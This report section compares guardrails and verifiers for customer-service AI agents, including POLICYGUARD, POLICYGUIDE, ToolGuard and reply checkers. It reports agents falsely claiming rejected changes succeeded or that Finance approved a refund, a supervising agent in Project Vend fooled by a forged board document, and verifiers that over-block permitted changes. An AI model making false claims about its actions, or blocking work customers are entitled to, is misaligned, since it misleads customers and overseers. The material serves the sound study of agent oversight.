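### Mistakes by the verifier

POLICYGUARD's verifiers wrongly approved two calls on refusal tasks. In one, Sonnet's verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card could cover a $192 fare difference. In the other, Gemini's verifier accepted the agent's claim that a certain flight existed on the requested date. The booking system rejected both calls, so no data changed and the runs counted as successes. But both verifiers relied on the agent's word when they should have looked for a tool result. Kang and colleagues suggest giving the verifier its own restricted lookup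 tool.

Gemini's verifier also blocked a change after the customer had written, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", on the grounds that this was not the literal answer "yes". On that task, the agent succeeded in all four runs without a guard but in only one with POLICYGUARD. On another task, the verifier required a full insurance offer after the customer had declined insurance, and successes fell from four to two.

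The first of these blocks is odd, because coping with different wordings is the main reason to use a language model here. Kang and colleagues criticise keyword matching in other guardrails for failing to do this. A verifier can recognise a paraphrase, but an operator still has to test whether it does, preferably with replies from real customers.

The verifier adds little cost but slows the agent down. With GPT 5.4, it raised the cost of 200 conversations from $10.83 to $13.08, an increase of about one cent per conversation. The average task time rose from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT 5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini. These averages include the additional messages after a block, and the delay mainly affects customers who want something changed.

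### The comparison with ToolGuard

ToolGuard's code guards helped GPT 5.4 but hurt Sonnet 4.6, which passed one more task that called for a refusal and eight fewer that called for a permitted change. ToolGuard blocked 79% of the data-changing tool calls that Sonnet proposed, compared with 37% for POLICYGUARD. Some blocks on permitted tasks may be correct, since the agent may have skipped a required step, but the eight lost tasks mean that more customers would have left without a change they were entitled to.

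With ToolGuard, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 each completed five permitted-change tasks in all four runs. Without it, Sonnet completed 13 and GPT 5.4 still completed five. Kang and colleagues interpret the shared figure as a limit set by the guards. The guard code gives the same wrong answer in every run, so even a stronger agent can't get past it.

In the POLICYGUARD paper, Kang and colleagues write that ToolGuard's guards receive no conversation history and therefore can't check steps such as confirmation. But in the POLICYGUIDE paper, which followed in August, they write that ToolGuard can use the conversation history.

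The original ToolGuard paper supports the later statement. Zwerdling and colleagues give every guard the chat history as one of its inputs. They explain that the history can show whether the customer agreed to an action, such as a cancellation.

In the public code, however, the function that runs a guard takes the tool's name, its arguments and a way to call other tools, but not the conversation. This is how AgentToolkit's *AI Agents Policy Adherence*, the instructions for using ToolGuard, describes it. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by four of ToolGuard's authors, includes an example of a cancellation guard whose only input is the reservation number. The guard looks up the booking time itself.

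Most likely, the paper describes a ToolGuard design that can read the conversation, but Kang and colleagues tested software that couldn't. If so, their experiment doesn't show how ToolGuard would perform as designed. It also doesn't prove that the missing conversation caused all the false blocks, since Zwerdling and colleagues had traced many false blocks in their own tests to faulty code that crashed before returning a decision.

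Even if a code guard received the messages, it would still have to determine whether "fine, go ahead then" means yes. It could search for certain words, but it would miss agreement phrased in other ways. It could instead call a language model, but then the guard would contain a verifier.

POLICYGUARD also helped against deliberate manipulation. When Kang and colleagues added false claims of approval or of completed checks, GPT 5.4 with POLICYGUARD still handled 88% to 96% of the refusal tasks correctly in all four runs, compared with 67% to 75% without a guard. Customers who persist and adapt to the agent's replies may be harder to stop. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences against simulated customers of this kind, and failures fell by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average.

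### Correct by luck

Suppose a customer writes that she booked this morning, and the agent cancels her ticket without looking up the booking. If she is right, the cancellation is allowed and the benchmark counts it as a success. Rabinovich and colleagues call this a *near-miss*. They replay ToolGuard's code for each change the agent made and search the earlier conversation for the lookups that the code needed. If a lookup or an equivalent is missing, the agent acted without checking the facts.

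Across six models, near-misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the airline conversations that included a change and reached the correct result. A customer who honestly misremembers something can turn such a near-miss into a real violation.

Kang and colleagues adapted the measure to count individual calls on tasks with permitted changes. POLICYGUARD reduced the near-miss rate from 14.7% to 4.2% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 33.8% to 29.1% for GPT 5.4 and from 18.5% to 15.9% for Gemini. The verifier had instructions to demand tool results, but more than a quarter of the changes it let through with GPT 5.4 lacked a required lookup.

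With ToolGuard, the rate rose for all three agents and more than doubled for Sonnet. This increase is less serious than it seems because ToolGuard's guards fetch the booking data themselves, making an estimated seven to ten lookups per conversation on these tasks. If the guard has read the booking time and found it within 24 hours, the cancellation doesn't break that rule, whether or not the agent has read it. A near-miss is more worrying with a verifier that has access only to what the agent has looked up.

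### Does the checker have to be separate?

A simpler system would have the agent check itself instead of calling a second model. Kang and colleagues tried this with GPT 5.4. Whenever the agent proposed a change, the program sent the proposal back with the policy and checklist the verifier would have received, and prompted the agent to review it.

Self-checking raised pass^4, the share of tasks the agent got right in all four runs, from 0.46 to 0.50. The separate verifier raised it to 0.58. The whole difference came from refusals. The agent got 18 of the 24 refusal tasks right in all four runs without a check, 20 when it checked itself, and 24 with the verifier. For permitted changes, it got five tasks right in all four runs in every case.

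The verifier was also GPT 5.4, so the advantage can't come from a different model's knowledge. One plausible reason is that the agent tends to approve its own plan after working towards it throughout the conversation, whereas the verifier starts fresh with one narrow question. Another is that the verifier's decision is binding, whereas an agent that reviews itself still makes the final decision. The experiment changed both at once, so its results can't separate their effects. It also tested only one model and one way of asking, and the gap was only four tasks.

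A second test had a similar result. For POLICYGUIDE, Kang and colleagues converted the policy into a flowchart of the whole procedure. GPT 5.4 completed 23 of the 50 airline tasks in all four runs without the flowchart, 24 with the flowchart in its own prompt, and 31 when an external verifier used the flowchart to track its progress.

The verifier can be a weaker model than the agent. Kang and colleagues kept GPT 5.4 as the agent but switched the verifier from GPT 5.4 to the smaller GPT 5.4-mini, which reaches a pass^4 of only 0.20 on these tasks when it is the agent. With the smaller verifier, pass^4 was 0.52, lower than with the full-size verifier but six points higher than with none. The typical check took 2.6 seconds instead of 7.9, which removed nearly all the delay.

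### Errors that models share

None of these tests paired an agent with a verifier from another company. Research on multiple-choice questions suggests that doing so may help less than expected, though a Gemini verifier might still catch some mistakes that a second copy of GPT 5.4 would repeat.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. Two versions of Llama did so 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one is based on the other. But a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. An operator who picks the two best models may therefore get two that make many of the same mistakes.

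Different models can make the same mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, each with ten possible answers. All 37 got 160 of the questions wrong. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one.

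Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer.

The operator could block a change whenever any one of several verifiers objects, instead of taking a majority vote. Judging by the 98.4%, at least one verifier would usually notice a mistake. But some objections would be wrong, like the complaint that the customer hadn't written the literal word "yes". With 15 verifiers, very few permitted changes would go through.

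These studies tested what models know, without a conversation or booking record to consult, so their percentages don't apply to verifiers. A model that doesn't know a point of Colombian law can't find it in the question, but a verifier that is unsure whether the customer agreed can reread her messages. Models can also share an error because they work from the same faulty text. In Kang and colleagues' main tests, all three verifiers used the checklist that GPT 5.4 had written, including its wrong baggage allowance, so switching the verifier to another company's model would not have removed that error.

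Giving the verifier better evidence may therefore help more than switching to another company's model. Sonnet's verifier lacked the gift card's balance, and switching models would not have supplied it.

### A manager for a shopkeeping agent

Anthropic, which develops Claude, tried looser supervision in a real shop. In the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. The Decoder reports that it lost money over the month-long trial by selling goods below cost and giving discounts. Most of these sales and discounts were bad business decisions that no fixed policy had ruled out.

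In the second phase, Anthropic added a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash above Claudius to set targets and increase the pressure to perform. According to The Decoder, the CEO was also responsible for approving strategies, and the business became profitable, with few weeks of negative margins.

Discounts fell by roughly 80% after the CEO's arrival, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend's Phase Two Is What Happens When You Let an AI Run a Business*, a secondary account. It also reports revenue of $408.75 on one day, which was 208% of the target, and progress of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000.

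We can't attribute all of this to the CEO, because Anthropic had also moved Claudius to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and given it better tools, including one that let it collect payment before ordering goods. There was also no parallel shop without a CEO for comparison. newsmode's *Project Vend*, a machine-written summary in Russian, reports that procedures and price checks helped more than pressure did.

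The supervision also failed at least once. According to a press account quoted on Hacker News, Claudius passed on a false document saying the board had suspended the CEO's power to approve decisions. The two agents discussed it, the CEO accepted it, and everything in the shop became free again.

This was easier with the CEO than it would be with POLICYGUARD's verifier, because the CEO held an open-ended conversation with the agent it supervised and relied on that agent for news about the board. A verifier answers one question about one proposed change and then stops, so the agent has less opportunity to persuade it. It can still be persuaded, since it reads the agent's messages too, and two of POLICYGUARD's verifiers accepted claims in them. For the shop's original problem, a few lines of code could have compared each price with what the item had cost.

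## How is a procedure of several steps enforced?

In τ²-bench, a telecom company's customer can't send picture messages. The company's support manual requires the agent to make sure first that her phone has service, then that mobile data works, and only then to look for causes specific to picture messages, such as a missing app permission. The agent must retest after each fix before moving on. Because the customer makes the fixes on her own phone, the agent may get the whole repair wrong without proposing a mutating call, in which case a guardrail that checks only those calls, like POLICYGUARD, would never run.

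Some procedures include a mutating call, but a check on that call covers only some of the steps. To collect an overdue bill, the agent must confirm that the bill is overdue, send a payment request, tell the customer to look for it, wait until she accepts, take the payment, and verify that the bill is marked as paid before telling her so. A check on the payment call can examine the earlier steps, but it can't make the agent verify the bill's status afterwards. It also can't take back a wrong instruction that the customer has already followed.

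### How much of a policy depends on order

Kang and colleagues extended their count of the airline's requirements to the shop and the telecom company, and added a group for requirements with a fixed order. A requirement has a fixed order if an action must come after the outcome of another required step, so that acting out of order is itself a violation.

| | Needs only the call's arguments | Needs the conversation or a lookup, in any order | Fixed order | Share with a fixed order |
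|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 14 | 27 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Shop | 0 | 27 | 1 | 3.6% |
| Telecom | 1 | 22 | 27 | 54.0% |

Some numbered lists of steps have no fixed order in this sense. Before adding data to a customer's plan, the telecom agent asks how much she wants and confirms the price, but a check on the final call can verify from the conversation that it did both. Of the 27 ordered telecom requirements, 20 come from the support manual, which has only 21 requirements. An operator may therefore have few ordered rules if its agent only changes bookings, but almost all of its rules may be ordered if the agent guides repairs.

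### Order between tool calls

If every step in a sequence is a tool call, ordinary code can enforce the order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AGENT-C, a system that does this. In one of the paper's examples, a shop customer asks to return a digital camera and gives her order number. An agent with a different guardrail, DynaGuard, opened the order and disclosed its details without first verifying her identity.

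AGENT-C allows that lookup only if an earlier identification call succeeded and returned the order's owner. It keeps a list of tool calls, their results and relevant data from the tools. A solver checks whether adding the proposed call would break a rule. If it would, the model has to generate a different call.

On the airline and shop tasks, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% follows from the design, as LEANGUARD's zero forbidden calls did. Task success, which is more informative, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Sonnet and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. But Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent also followed the policy, so preventing violations directly raises this figure.

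AGENT-C can require an identity check before an order lookup. But its list doesn't include what the agent told the customer to do, so it can't determine whether the agent had the customer turn off airplane mode before moving on to the next test.

### How POLICYGUIDE follows the procedure

Kang and colleagues designed POLICYGUIDE, published in August 2026, to cover those steps too. Before the agent goes into service, a language model converts the policy into a graph, a flowchart that software can process. Each node describes who has to act in one step, what they should do, and what would show that they have done it. Some nodes are decisions with several branches, and others authorise a particular mutating tool.

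The model first lists the kinds of request and the procedures they share, then writes a branch of the graph for each kind and connects the branches. Software checks that every step can be reached and that every tool that changes data has a node authorising it. The telecom graph has 127 nodes, five of which authorise a tool. The software flagged only the tool that turns roaming off, because no path led to it. The graph was right to omit that path, since the policy never permits the agent to turn roaming off. Kang and colleagues also compared the graphs with the policies by hand but didn't edit the graphs.

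The verifier runs each time the customer writes, before the agent answers. It receives the policy, the tool descriptions, the graph, the conversation and a saved record of her open requests. It first updates the list of requests to include any she has added and remove any she has dropped. For each open request, it then starts at the saved position and checks the nodes in order, stopping at the first whose condition the conversation doesn't satisfy. As with POLICYGUARD, the verifier accepts the customer's word only for what she wants and requires a tool result for other facts.

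The verifier returns the new positions and an instruction for the agent. Ordinary code saves the positions, rejects any node that doesn't exist in the graph, and works out which mutating tools the agent may now use. The program then adds the instruction to the agent's input.

In one example, a customer asks for a seat on a specific flight, and the agent immediately tries to book it. The verifier stops at the first unmet step and has the agent ask for her user ID. After her next message, it has the agent load her record. The next instructions cover the flight search, payment, baggage, insurance and a summary for her to confirm. The graph authorises the booking tool only after these steps.

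If the agent proposes a call that would change data and the current position in the procedure doesn't authorise it, the program removes the call before it runs, and the verifier runs again to produce a correction. The program intercepts only one such call per customer message, so an immediate retry gets through. Kang and colleagues tested this at 13 saved points in airline conversations. The program blocked the first unauthorised call every time, then let through all 130 calls when the test forced ten retries at each point. If the verifier itself fails, the conversation continues without it. The tested version is therefore advisory and doesn't guarantee that the agent follows the procedure.

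### The coverage condition

A guarantee would require the check to run wherever the agent could first depart from the procedure. Kang and colleagues state this precisely. Let L be the set of complete conversations that follow the procedure. A partial conversation τ is *valid* if some continuation ρ would turn it into one of them:

P = {τ : τρ ∈ L for some ρ}.

A *first deviation* is a pair (τ, e) in which τ is valid and can actually arise, e is a possible next action by the agent, and τ followed by e is no longer valid. Let D be the set of all first deviations, and let C be the ones for which the check runs after τ but before e takes effect. The procedure stays intact in every possible conversation if and only if

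C = D.

The theorem assumes an ideal verifier, which never misjudges a step and whose refusals the agent can't override. If the verifier covers every first deviation, it stops each one, and the conversation always stays in P. Otherwise, the agent can take an uncovered step unchecked, and a later check can't repair the damage, because a deviation is a step after which no continuation can make the conversation compliant.

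A check on mutating calls is therefore enough only if the first deviation from the procedure is always a mutating call. In the picture-message repair, the first deviation could instead be an instruction to change app permissions on a phone with no service.

The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, but an operator can still use it by listing the points where the agent could first go wrong and seeing whether a check runs at each one. POLICYGUIDE fails this test because the agent can take several steps between two customer messages, and the verifier may not run before a wrong one. The verifier can also be wrong, and the agent can ignore most of POLICYGUIDE's instructions.

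### Results in three domains

Kang and colleagues again used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table shows pass^4.

| | No guard | POLICYGUARD | POLICYGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 |
| Shop (114 tasks) | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 |
| Telecom (114 tasks) | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 |
| Mean | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Most of the improvement came from telecom, where the number of tasks completed all four times rose from 22 to 70. In the shop, it rose from 68 to 70, which could easily be chance. POLICYGUIDE's lead over POLICYGUARD on the airline tasks could also be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −8 to +16 points).

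POLICYGUIDE helped customers who were entitled to a change, unlike guards that only block. With it, the agent completed 39 of 71 such telecom tasks in all four runs, up from three, and nine of 26 such airline tasks, up from five. It was slightly less reliable than POLICYGUARD at refusing forbidden airline requests. It got 22 of 24 of those tasks right in all four runs, while POLICYGUARD got all 24 right.

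GPT 5.4 was the only model tested on the telecom tasks, and it did badly on them without a guard. An agent already good at guiding repairs would have less to gain from one. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a pass^4 of 0.78 with both POLICYGUARD and POLICYGUIDE, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.60 with POLICYGUARD and 0.68 with POLICYGUIDE.

The benchmark grades only the outcome, so two of the authors independently wrote rules for the required order of steps, compared them, and checked 160 runs of 40 telecom tasks against the agreed version. With POLICYGUIDE, 90 runs (56.2%) reached the right outcome and followed the whole procedure, compared with 28 (17.5%) without a guard. Even with POLICYGUIDE, more than a third of the 142 runs that reached the right outcome broke a rule on the way.

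Of the 18 runs that failed, ten ended when the verifier sent the customer to a human even though the policy still offered a repair. In the other eight, the agent wrote that a transfer was needed but didn't call the transfer tool before the next check, which is the kind of gap the theorem describes.

The guidance adds $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation, compared with about a cent for POLICYGUARD on the airline tasks. The average telecom task took 45.5 seconds without the guidance and about four minutes with it, including the simulated customer's replies.

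### Removing the graph or the tracker

Two further versions test whether POLICYGUIDE needs both the graph and the external verifier. One puts the graph in the agent's prompt and removes the verifier, along with the saved positions, the instructions and the interception of calls. The other keeps the verifier and its saved record of requests but replaces the graph with the original policy text. The table again shows pass^4, for 40 shop tasks and 40 telecom tasks.

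| | No guard | Graph in the agent's prompt | Verifier without the graph | POLICYGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.520 | 0.620 |
| Shop | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.575 | 0.725 |
| Telecom | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.350 | 0.675 |

In telecom, neither part helped much without the other. Of the 19 tasks with permitted changes, the agent completed 13 all four times with the full system, but only one with either part alone. In the shop, the agent did worse when it was given the graph, perhaps because a long flowchart hinders the agent when few rules depend on order.

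One result from the telecom audit, however, favors putting the graph in the agent's own prompt. Among runs that reached the right outcome, the agent with the graph in its prompt had followed the procedure in 63 of 78 (81%), compared with 90 of 142 (63%) for the full system. The full system succeeded on many more runs, probably including harder ones, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, an agent given the graph can evidently follow it, even if it completes fewer tasks.

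### Letting a workflow run the conversation

POLICYGUIDE leaves the agent in control and corrects it, but the operator can instead give control to ordinary software. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes this design in platforms such as Coze, Dify and Flowise. A program moves the conversation from one fixed step to the next and calls the language model only for limited jobs, such as wording a reply, extracting a value for a tool call, or classifying what the customer wants. The model can't skip an identity check if the program has no path around it.

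Pavez (2026), in *AI agent guardrails*, argues for this approach on behalf of Replicant, which sells customer-service agents. In one example, code checks whether an order is eligible before the cancellation workflow can begin. In another, the agent must tell callers from New York about a health plan, and code triggers the announcement as soon as a caller gives New York as her state. A guard that only blocks actions can't make a required step happen. Pavez claims that Replicant's design "guarantees critical steps are never skipped" but gives no data.

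Salesforce, another vendor, has moved in the same direction. The Information reported that its executives were telling customers that its agent product, Agentforce, sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* adds that agents lost focus when users asked distracting questions. Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, denied a loss of trust when Morgan interviewed him for *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, but said that models reason less consistently as processes become more complex. These observations are plausible, since Salesforce has many deployments, but the company also sells the remedy, an agent scripting language called Agent Script.

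In *Beyond IVR* (2026), Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, who also work for a vendor (Observe.AI), tested two kinds of agent in 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecom. One kind had the whole procedure in its prompt. The other received one step at a time, and code selected the next step and changed the available tools after each tool result. A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, unnecessary or out of order. Otherwise, its score was the share of values in its tool calls that were correct.

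With GPT-4o, the average score rose from 0.564 with the single prompt to 0.717 with the step-by-step design. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with the step-by-step design, higher than GPT-4o with the single prompt. When the customer supplied everything and every tool worked, the two GPT-4o designs scored nearly the same (0.871 and 0.873). The difference came from conversations in which a tool failed (0.511 with the single prompt, 0.857 step by step) or the customer lacked some required information (0.309 and 0.530). In those conversations, agents with the single prompt often carried on anyway. These are old models, and newer ones may stop more reliably.

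### Customers who leave the script

The simulated customers in that experiment followed a predefined path, so it couldn't measure the main drawback of fixed workflows. Shi and colleagues point out that the designer has to add many extra routes to let a patient who is booking a hospital appointment ask about her condition and then return to the booking. Customers also change their minds, skip ahead, go back, or answer a question with another question.

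Rigid rules can cause similar trouble in an otherwise flexible agent. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a service agent that had begun recommending competitors' software. The company told it never to mention another company's product, so it could not help customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee.

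In FlowAgent, which Shi and colleagues built, the model chooses the next step, but software warns it about steps it can't take yet and rejects any whose preconditions haven't been met. For example, the model can't report the result of a hospital booking before calling the booking tool.

On the developers' own dataset, FlowAgent with GPT-4o gave customers what they came for in 67.7% of ordinary conversations but only 32.0% of those in which customers strayed from the procedure. The success rate of an agent with the procedure as plain text in its prompt fell from 62.5% to 18.0%. Shi and colleagues describe FlowAgent's decline as slight, which fits their measure of partial progress (a fall from 85.1% to 75.2%) but not its success rate.

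Kang and colleagues compared FlowAgent with POLICYGUIDE on 40 telecom tasks, using GPT 5.4 and the same graph, which they converted into FlowAgent's format. Measured by pass^4, POLICYGUIDE completed 27 tasks (0.675), FlowAgent 14 (0.350), POLICYGUARD 13 and the unguarded agent 10. The model still steers the conversation in FlowAgent, so the result doesn't show that guidance beats a fixed workflow. FlowAgent's software also checked only the order of the agent's tool calls and whether it repeated them, so it had little influence over repairs on the customer's phone. The comparison didn't include a fully fixed workflow, which might do well on these tasks because a troubleshooting manual is already close to a flowchart.

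### Evidence from deployments

The best independent evidence on what companies use comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of the builders of 86 deployed systems, conducted between April and November 2025. Sixteen of the 20 teams had defined the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one system for insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks, but the model works freely within each step. Systems that served people outside the company had especially tight restrictions, including fixed sequences of actions and mandatory human approval at critical steps.

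Speed was the main difficulty for the voice agents in the study, which have to keep up with a human conversation. POLICYGUIDE makes a task take more than five times as long, so it would be hard to use on the phone in its present form.

Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their professional networks and studied only systems that had reached at least a pilot. The teams they interviewed preferred fixed workflows mainly for control and reliability, but the interviews didn't measure whether those workflows reduced mistakes. The public evidence for 2026 seems to come mostly from vendors. Balaji and colleagues report that Observe.AI's step-by-step design "reliably" handles more than 6,000 calls a day, but they don't say how many of those calls go wrong.

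## How are messages checked before the customer reads them?

A guard on the cancellation tool can refuse to cancel the 36-hour-old ticket, but it can't stop the agent from telling the customer, "Your ticket will be refunded." The customer would then expect a refund even though the booking hasn't changed. To block that message, the operator has to check the reply itself.

A promise of a refund can be wrong for two reasons. The policy may forbid the refund, or nobody may have started a refund that the policy allows. A check for one problem can miss the other.

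Current models make both kinds of false statement. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, tested 19 models in simulated business systems. In most tasks, the software rejected every change the agent attempted and notified the agent. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 290 contained a false claim about an action or a record, most often that a rejected change had gone through. Another 93 contained a promise that no record supported. In one run, a customer demanded a refund that her contract didn't provide for, and the model told her that Finance had approved it, though it had never contacted Finance.

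Every task contained a feature that could mislead the agent, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. The benchmark also runs on a product made by the researchers' company.

### Promises with nothing behind them

In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a checker for promises the agent can't keep or hasn't acted on. If the agent has no tool that can refund a ticket, "your ticket will be refunded" is an *empty commitment*. If it has the tool but didn't call it, the promise is *unanchored*. If the agent writes "your ticket has been refunded" without making any tool call, that is a *false action claim*.

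The checker needs only the agent's latest turn and a description of what the agent can do. A language model first extracts each promise from the reply, along with who must act, when, and what abilities the action requires. Ordinary code then compares the promise with the agent's tools and searches the turn for a matching tool call. A second prompt to a language model checks claims that something has already happened.

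In the airline example, the code would flag the reply because the agent has a cancellation tool but didn't call it. However, the code doesn't compare a call's arguments with the promise. It would treat the promise as supported even if the agent had cancelled the wrong reservation, or had cancelled the 36-hour-old ticket against the policy.

Tang and colleagues tested models on 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. When four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters had no tools and no information about what they could do between messages, 45.9% of their replies contained an empty commitment or a false action claim. The rate was 12.0% for requests from a customer-support dataset, but there were only 26 of those requests.

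GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of its replies in the same condition and made no false action claim in 5,860 replies across all conditions, but it was also the judge of its own replies. Sadon and colleagues used code and human reviewers, and found at least one false claim about an action or a record from every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol. The different graders may explain the gap. The refusals may also contribute, because a model that reports honestly when its tools work may still misreport a change that the system has rejected.

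Telling the open models what they could and couldn't do reduced failures by 20.9 percentage points when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduling tool. A guard that ran the checker on each reply and had the model rewrite flagged ones reduced failures by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 points with the scheduling tool. The same checker also measured the failures, so part of this reduction comes from the design of the test. Rewriting a reply also doesn't make the missing tool call, so a customer entitled to a refund would get an honest reply but no money.

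The checker caught 92% of the replies that humans had labelled as failed, but only 69% of the replies it flagged had failed. It typically mistook an honest refusal or a clarifying question for an empty promise. Tang and colleagues had chosen half of the labelled replies because the checker had found a promise or a false claim in them. Fewer replies are wrong in ordinary conversations, so a larger share of its flags there would probably be false alarms.

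### Comparing a reply with its sources

To determine whether the policy allows the refund, a check needs sources to compare the reply with, such as the relevant policy passages and the booking record. It splits the reply into claims, tests whether the sources support each one, and then releases or withholds the message based on the results.

Suppose the agent writes, "Your ticket will be refunded because you booked less than 24 hours ago. The money will arrive within 5 to 7 business days." This message contains three claims. The policy supports the payment time. The booking record contradicts the claim that the customer booked less than 24 hours ago, and the policy and record together contradict the promised refund. A check with only the policy couldn't settle the booking or refund claim, because the policy doesn't contain the customer's booking time.

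*HalluGuard* (2025) describes small models for this kind of check and distinguishes claims that the source supports, contradicts, or can't verify. The check has to stop both contradicted and unverifiable claims, since Air Canada's bereavement answer contradicted its source and Cursor's invented login rule was probably unverifiable. It first has to leave out sentences that make no factual claim, such as "I'm sorry to hear that", or it will stop them for lacking a source.

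HalluGuard generates contradictory examples with a prompt that calls for errors a reader could identify "upon a quick read". Real mistakes can be harder to spot. For example, a reply that describes the insurance rule correctly but omits the condition about the reason for cancelling looks much like the policy.

Ordinary code can check amounts and dates. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes software that looks for exact or approximate matches between values in a reply and values in the source, and checks the arithmetic. If the agent promises $208 and the booking shows a fare of $180, the code will find the mismatch. But a reply such as "Your ticket will be refunded" contains no value to match, so this method would let it pass even if it was wrong.

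Many tests of source checks use RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 model replies in which people marked passages that conflict with the source or have no basis in it. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector called Jev on RAGTruth and reports its *AUROC*, the chance that it gives a random faulty reply a higher score than a random sound one. Guessing would give 0.5. Jev reached 0.788 when asked a general question and 0.880 when asked specifically about faithfulness to the source, so an operator should test the wording of the question as well as the model.

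In a version of the test with longer conversations, Jev reached 0.976, but its yes-or-no verdicts had an F1 of only 0.522. Only 12 replies in that test were faulty, so even a few false alarms could outweigh the correct detections. In one false alarm, the final reply mentioned an invented report only in order to retract it. An airline's check could make the same mistake with "I was wrong to say that your ticket will be refunded." If it blocked this correction, the customer would still believe the first message.

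Detectors also miss errors. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector missed 203 answers that human annotators had marked as containing hallucinations. The automatic judges that measured the remaining errors often disagreed, so an operator shouldn't rely on a low error rate from a single judge.

RAGTruth's replies come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral and Llama 2, and newer models may make different mistakes. Its annotators also compared each reply only with the source supplied, so a reply that repeats an outdated rule from that source counts as correct. For example, if an airline shortened its free cancellation period from 48 hours to 24 but left the old page online, a check against that page would release a reply promising a refund to a customer who cancelled after 36 hours.

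Sadon and colleagues tested something similar with false records. In one task, Slack messages said that a support ticket had been reopened, but the ticketing system showed it as solved. Agents were asked to check Slack first, and 16 of the 19 models reported the wrong status, in 47 of 57 runs. False pages in each of three document systems misled the models in 42 or 43 of 57 runs.

Sadon and colleagues wrote these records to mislead, and they tested agents rather than checkers. But a checker that reads the same false page as the agent could easily approve the agent's false answer. Sadon and colleagues recommend that agents follow the record the company relies on and mention any conflict. The airline's reply check could use the current policy file and the live booking system, even if the agent found its answer in the help centre.

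### Translating a reply into logic

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which uses logic to determine whether a reply follows from a policy. It works on text, while AWS's newer Greenlight service applies logic to tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

The operator first uploads a policy document, and a language model extracts a list of variables and the rules that connect them. For the airline, the variables could include the hours since booking, the cabin, whether the customer has insurance, and whether she is entitled to a refund. The operator reviews the rules and tests them with sample questions and answers.

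When the agent writes a reply, language models translate the conversation into premises P, such as "booked 36 hours ago", and a conclusion C, such as "entitled to a refund". A solver then checks both against the policy rules M. In the table, ⊨ means "logically implies".

| Verdict | Condition | What it means for "your ticket will be refunded" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | The rules and the stated facts prove that the customer is entitled to the refund |
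| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | They prove that she is not |
| Satisfiable | Neither | It depends on something the text doesn't say |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The stated facts contradict the rules |

If the text says that her economy ticket is 36 hours old and uninsured, and that the airline hasn't cancelled the flight, the verdict is "invalid", and the feedback includes the rules that led to it. If the text says only that she booked yesterday, the verdict is "satisfiable", and the feedback gives one scenario in which the promise is true and one in which it is false, such as booking 18 hours ago and booking 36 hours ago.

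This is stricter than the solver check that Winston and colleagues used for tool calls, where a call only had to be consistent with the rules. Automated Reasoning checks would return "satisfiable" for the 36-hour-old ticket under their faulty one-way rule about the first 24 hours, because nothing proves that the customer is entitled to a refund. The faulty rule does no harm if the operator releases only replies found "valid".

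The translation can still go wrong, so the service has several models translate the same text and uses the solver to compare their versions. If agreement falls below a threshold, the service returns "translation ambiguous", as described in AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. An accurate translation depends most on the variables' descriptions, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*. If the refund variable's description mentions only cancellations, the models might not connect it with "your ticket will be refunded".

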